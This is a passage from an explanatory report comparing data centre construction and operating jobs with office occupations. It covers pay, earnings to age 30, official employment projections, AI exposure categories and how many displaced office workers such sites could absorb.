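Four weeks of training is enough for a narrow job like installing fibre, but it doesn't replace an apprenticeship. The recruiting page advertises "a stable career", but the training leads to construction work, which moves to another site once the cables are installed. Data centre technicians also work with racks and cables, so a graduate with some hardware knowledge could apply for a permanent post. But a 100 MW building has only about 14 such posts, so only a few of the thousands of graduates could expect to get one.

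### From building to operating

An electrician who has finished an apprenticeship meets most employers' minimum requirements for a facilities technician, and possibly even Google's five years of electrical work. Construction electricians also work on the same equipment as operating technicians. An advert for travelling electricians on ResumeGeni (2026) lists switchgear, transformers and backup power systems, and helping to start everything up. In an operating job, an electrician has to learn to find faults in this equipment while the building is running, follow written procedures and understand the cooling.

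Pipefitters know the pumps and valves but usually have more to learn about power. Controls jobs are the hardest for either trade to move into. Per Scholas' *The Skilled Trades Roles Behind Every Data Center* describes building automation as a mixture of cooling, electrical and IT knowledge that fits no traditional trade. Construction workers also compete with people from other industries for operating jobs. The staffing firm Kelly Services advises data centre employers to recruit from telecoms and electricity grids, according to Kalser (2026), in *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*.

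The bigger obstacle is the small number of permanent jobs. If 500 of the 1,500 workers at the peak are electricians and pipefitters, the building's 16 facilities posts could employ about one in thirty of them. Those who help test the equipment have the best chance of being hired, because they already know the site when the operator is recruiting.

When an electrician moves from construction to an operating job, the change in pay depends on the region. A Local 26 journeyman who became a technician at the national median wage of $37.80 an hour would take a 39 per cent pay cut, though operators in Northern Virginia may well pay more than the median. In Abilene, the same wage would be slightly above the data centre's construction rate, and the electrician would lose only the overtime.

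Unlike a construction job, a technician's job doesn't end when the building is finished. It is in one place, with 12-hour shifts that average 42 hours a week. Some of those shifts are at night, which most builders avoid. A technician on that rota earns about $86,500 a year at the median wage, and a Local 26 journeyman earns as much in 35 ordinary weeks. Leaving aside benefits, the journeyman could be out of work for 17 weeks every year and still match the technician's pay.

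Some electricians avoid choosing between construction and operating jobs by working for a contractor that maintains data centres. JLARC counts electricians and pipefitters among the contract workers who are on site full time.

### If building slows

The industry responds to complaints that construction jobs are temporary by saying that builders move from one project to the next. In *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026), a Google data centre manager describes the trades as careers with "long-term financial stability". That has been broadly true for electricians in Northern Virginia over the past decade.

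However, construction jobs depend on how many data centres companies are building, while operating jobs depend on how many exist. If a region completes four buildings a year, each like the one in the example, it keeps 5,400 builders in constant work, and after ten years its 40 buildings employ 2,000 operating staff. If companies then build only two a year, 2,700 builders lose their jobs, although the number of operating staff keeps growing. Refits would employ about 1,080 people at the rate assumed above, which is some protection, but much less than the industry's argument requires.

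Nearly half of Local 26's current work is at data centres. If the same share of its members work there, that is about 7,000 electricians, and halving data centre construction would leave about 3,500 of them looking for other projects. Members are already worried, and one told Hsu that they constantly hear about moratoriums on new sites. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans did not want an AI data centre in their area.

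The effect on those workers would depend on why building slowed. If local opposition were the cause, many could move to hospitals, power stations and housebuilders, which also need electricians; one nuclear plant in Wyoming may need 500 to 800. The workers would then mostly lose pay, perhaps going from $35 an hour back towards $20 in a town like Abilene.

A recession would be much worse, because other construction would shrink at the same time. In the 2008 downturn, nearly one in four of the IBEW's construction members were out of work. Other construction is already weak in places. In the contractors' survey, 55 per cent of firms said at least one of their projects other than data centres had been cancelled, postponed or cut back in the previous six months.

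## How the operating jobs compare with knowledge work

Knowledge work loosely means jobs that mainly involve handling information, usually at a desk. The comparisons below use five American occupations: software developers, systems administrators, accountants, customer service representatives and computer support staff. About seven million people do these jobs, at least seventy times as many as operate data centres.

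"Computer support staff" here means user support specialists, who work on help desks. The comparison leaves out network support specialists because some of them are probably data centre technicians.

### Pay and qualifications

| Occupation | 10th percentile, May 2025 | Median | 90th percentile | Usual way in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software developers | $82,460 | $135,980 | $214,670 | Bachelor's degree |
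| Systems administrators | $62,640 | $99,130 | $155,050 | Bachelor's degree |
| Accountants and auditors | $56,020 | $83,680 | $144,090 | Bachelor's degree |
| Computer support staff | $40,980 | $61,860 | $100,540 | Some college, or a diploma and IT certificates |
| Customer service representatives | $31,750 | $44,770 | $63,590 | High school diploma |

More than nine in ten software developers earn more than the median facilities technician, who makes about $78,600. The developers' figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The median accountant earns only about $5,000 more than the median technician, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 13-2011.00*. But the best-paid tenth of accountants earn over $144,000, compared with about $125,000 for the best-paid tenth in the occupation that most closely matches facilities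 technician.

Among jobs that don't need a degree, however, the median wage for help-desk work is almost the same as the $62,000 or so estimated earlier for a data centre technician (O*NET OnLine, *National Wages 15-1232.00*). A customer service representative on the median wage (O*NET OnLine, *National Wages 43-4051.00*) would gain about $17,000 by becoming a technician at the estimated wage, but lose nearly $7,000 by becoming a guard.

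These figures leave out overtime and night pay, which could bring a facilities technician on nights to about $95,000. That is more than the median accountant earns and close to the median for systems administrators. The figures also leave out the shares that developers at big technology companies often receive, so those developers' real lead is wider than the table shows.

### Earnings to age 30

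A degree costs four years of wages as well as tuition, so a technician starts well ahead of a graduate. The next table estimates how much each person has earned by their 30th birthday, in 2025 dollars and before tax. It rests on these assumptions:

- Everyone leaves school at 18. In each office job, and as a data centre technician, they earn the 10th percentile wage for four years and the median after that.
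- A degree takes four years and costs $15,000 a year, and students earn nothing.
- The facilities technician spends five years as an apprentice electrician on $42,640, three as an electrician on $63,190, and four at a data centre on $78,620.
- The data centre technician's wages are halfway between those of computer repairers and network support specialists.

| Path | Years of work by 30 | Total by 30, less tuition | Yearly pay at 30 |
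| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software developer | 8 | $814,000 | $135,980 |
| Facilities technician, through an apprenticeship | 12 | $717,000 | $78,620 |
| Data centre technician | 12 | $662,000 | $62,000 |
| Computer support, without a degree | 12 | $659,000 | $61,860 |
| Systems administrator | 8 | $587,000 | $99,130 |
| Accountant | 8 | $499,000 | $83,680 |
| Customer service representative | 12 | $485,000 | $44,770 |

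The developer's total overtakes the facilities technician's at about age 28, and the systems administrator's catches up at about 36. An accountant on the median wage does not catch up before retirement, and accountants who become certified fall further behind. Certification requires 150 semester hours of college, 30 more than an ordinary degree, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*. If that takes a fifth year, the accountant's total at 30 drops to about $400,000.

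Tuition matters less than the lost wages. Even if all the degrees were free, the order of the table would stay the same. Moving the facilities technician to $78,620 at age 26 is a generous assumption, since that median includes people with decades of experience. But someone who kept earning the electricians' median would still have earned about $656,000 by 30, more than the systems administrator or the accountant.

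Promotion could change the result a lot. An accountant who reached the top quarter of the profession at 30, on $109,810, would catch up at 37 with a technician still on the median. The table also relies on wages staying at 2025 levels, which is a big assumption for someone who starts a computing degree now and graduates in the early 2030s.

### Promotion, hours and place of work

Office jobs offer more opportunities for promotion. Help-desk staff often become systems administrators, security analysts or software developers, and developers can become IT managers, whose median pay is $175,140. The example data centre has four managers and office staff among its 50 people, so a technician there may wait years for one of them to leave, or have to move to another site. Promotion should be easier in Northern Virginia, where many operators are hiring. Electricians can also become master electricians,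 supervisors or project managers outside the industry.

About half the people at the example data centre work on rotas that cover every hour of the year, whereas most developers and accountants can expect not to work overnight. Some knowledge work does involve unusual hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* mentions evenings, nights and weekends, some help desks run around the clock, and accountants work long hours in tax season.

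The physical demands differ more. Electricians stand and kneel for long periods, sometimes in cramped spaces, and their common injuries include shocks, falls and burns. A 55-year-old office worker with a bad back could probably work as a security guard but might struggle with 12 hours of lifting servers.

Some accountants and support staff can work from home, but almost nobody who repairs pumps or servers can. That is a drawback for the worker, but it helps the town keep the jobs. A company can move a help desk to another state or country in a few months, but someone has to be in the building to fix a failed server.

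### Official projections

BLS projects that total American employment will grow by 3.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035. The next table combines figures from those projections with some from the previous round, which covers 2024 to 2034.

| Occupation | Jobs at the start | Projected change | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | +174,700 (+10%) | 2025–35 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,579,800 | +72,800 (+5%) | 2024–34 |
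| Systems administrators | 331,500 | −13,800 (−4%) | 2024–34 |
| Computer support staff | 729,500 | −27,000 (−4%) | 2024–34 |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | −141,800 (−5%) | 2025–35 |
| *Electricians* | 821,000 | +75,900 (+9%) | 2025–35 |
| *Network support specialists* | 152,700 | +2,800 (+2%) | 2024–34 |

The last two rows show the official occupations that most closely match some of the technical staff at a data centre, though most people in both occupations work elsewhere. The customer service figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*.

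The official forecast is that the five office occupations together will gain about 65,000 jobs, though the mix of office work will change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the fall in help-desk jobs to chatbots and other automated tools. Systems administrators are losing tasks to software developers and to outside firms that run networks as a service. The bureau expects automation to take over accountants' routine work, such as data entry, without reducing the number of accounting jobs.

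The forecast gain in developer jobs is 39 per cent lower than a year earlier, when it was 287,900, according to ACTE's *BLS Releases 2024-34 Employment Projections*, a summary by an American association for vocational education. The forecast gain for electricians has hardly changed from 77,400. Another cut of the same size to the developer forecast would turn the five occupations' combined gain into a loss of about 48,000.

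The forecasts may also be slow to reflect AI. BLS generally adjusts them for new technology only when it has convincing evidence of a lasting change. This rule is sensible for most technologies, but its forecasts will lag when a technology improves quickly.

### Exposure to AI

In August 2026, BLS also began to sort occupations by their exposure to AI. Its method, set out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, combines five sources. Three estimate how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, and the other two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. BLS ranks all 831 occupations on each source, takes each occupation's median rank within each of the two groups of sources, and uses a clustering algorithm to sort the occupations into four categories, from low to very high.

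TechInformed reports that customer service representatives are in the top category, along with web developers and 204 other occupations. The low category is for work that AI's abilities don't match well. Wiring a circuit and replacing a pump bearing seem to belong there. LinkUp, which sells data on job adverts, calls electricians the least exposed of the growing jobs it describes in *Where AI is growing labor demand*.

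These categories give a rough idea of who is more at risk, but BLS warns against reading them as forecasts of job losses. They do not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. The three theoretical sources assume AI no better than what existed in mid-2023, and today's systems can do far more. The measures also focus on language models, so a robot that swaps cables would not raise a data centre technician's score. Technicians' exposure is therefore probably higher than their category implies, although it should still be well below that of someone who answers customers' questions by chat.

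### Room for displaced office workers

If AI does push people out of offices, data centres can employ very few of them. There are two rough ways to estimate how many operating jobs the planned sites will bring:

- At 50 workers each, the 700 or so American data centres that Revelio counted under construction would need 35,000 people.
- At Virginia's pace in fiscal 2025, scaled up in the same way as the earlier national estimate, the Americas would add about 6,400 jobs a year, or 64,000 in a decade.

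A reasonable middle estimate is 50,000 new jobs over ten years. If Virginia's totals leave out contract workers, the second estimate doubles to almost 130,000. Delays would lower the number, at least at first. LinkUp cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50 to 60 per cent of planned capacity will open on schedule.

BLS projects that office and administrative support jobs, a group that includes customer service, will fall by 752,100 by 2035. Fifty thousand new jobs would replace about 7 per cent of those lost, and 130,000 would replace about 17 per cent.

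Most of the 50,000 jobs would also be hard for an office worker to get, or not worth taking. If the mix of jobs matched the example building, about 16,000 would be for facilities technicians, who need years in a trade. Another 16,000 would be for guards, cleaners and stores staff, who mostly earn less than customer service representatives. About 14,000 would be for data centre technicians, for which a diploma and some knowledge of hardware may be enough. The three shrinking occupations in the projections table are projected to lose about 183,000 jobs in total, or about 13 for each data centre technician job.

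Newcomers can also fill jobs that people leave. With 70,000 operating staff and 15 per cent leaving each year, there would be about 10,500 openings a year on top of 5,000 new jobs. That is similar to the 14,300 a year that BLS projects for systems administrators, a shrinking occupation. But technicians from rival sites would fill some of the data centre vacancies.

LinkUp counted about 10,700 job adverts for data centre roles in early 2026, up from about 7,000 in early 2023. The 2026 count equals one advert for every 650 people in the five office occupations. Adverts for data centre electricians rose from about 15 to 200. The true number of openings is probably higher, since electrical contractors and union halls fill many jobs without an advert that mentions data centres.

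The skilled trades as a whole have many more openings than data centres do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 72,700 openings for electricians each year, mostly to replace people who leave the occupation. An office worker who retrained as an electrician could work in houses, factories and hospitals as well as data centres, but would usually have to serve an apprenticeship on lower pay first.

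### Who is actually moving

Recruiters have encouraged laid-off office workers to move into data centre jobs. Angelo (2026), in *This talent CEO says laid-off tech workers are ignoring a $300K*, quotes Carrie Charles, who runs the staffing firm Broadstaff. Charles describes data centre technician jobs as "almost like a white-collar trade job" and says that electricians with specialised knowledge, such as liquid cooling, can earn $300,000. The same article cites lower estimates from Glassdoor, with a median of $71,000 for advanced technicians and a maximum of $110,000 for senior electricians. Broadstaff makes its money by filling these jobs, so the lower figures are a safer guide for a laid-off programmer. The article's figure of 81,000 openings a year covers electricians of every kind, and the newer projection is lower.

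A 2025 survey by FlexJobs, a job site, found that 62 per cent of white-collar workers would leave the office for a trade if it offered better stability and pay. That condition matters because, although a trade might well pay a customer service representative more, the typical developer would take a pay cut of at least 40 per cent to become a facilities technician.

Research by SupplyHouse, which sells plumbing and heating parts, found that about one in four members of Generation Z were seriously considering a career in the trades or actively pursuing one. The figure combines people who are only considering a trade with people who have already started an apprenticeship. Many of them have never had an office job, so they would not be leaving one for a trade.

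Nobody seems to publish figures on how many office workers have moved into data centre jobs, and official statistics have no category that would show it. Applications for electrical apprenticeships rose between 2022 and 2024, which is evidence of what people did and not just what they said, but the totals don't separate former accountants from school leavers. Operators could find out from their own files, since applicants list their previous jobs.
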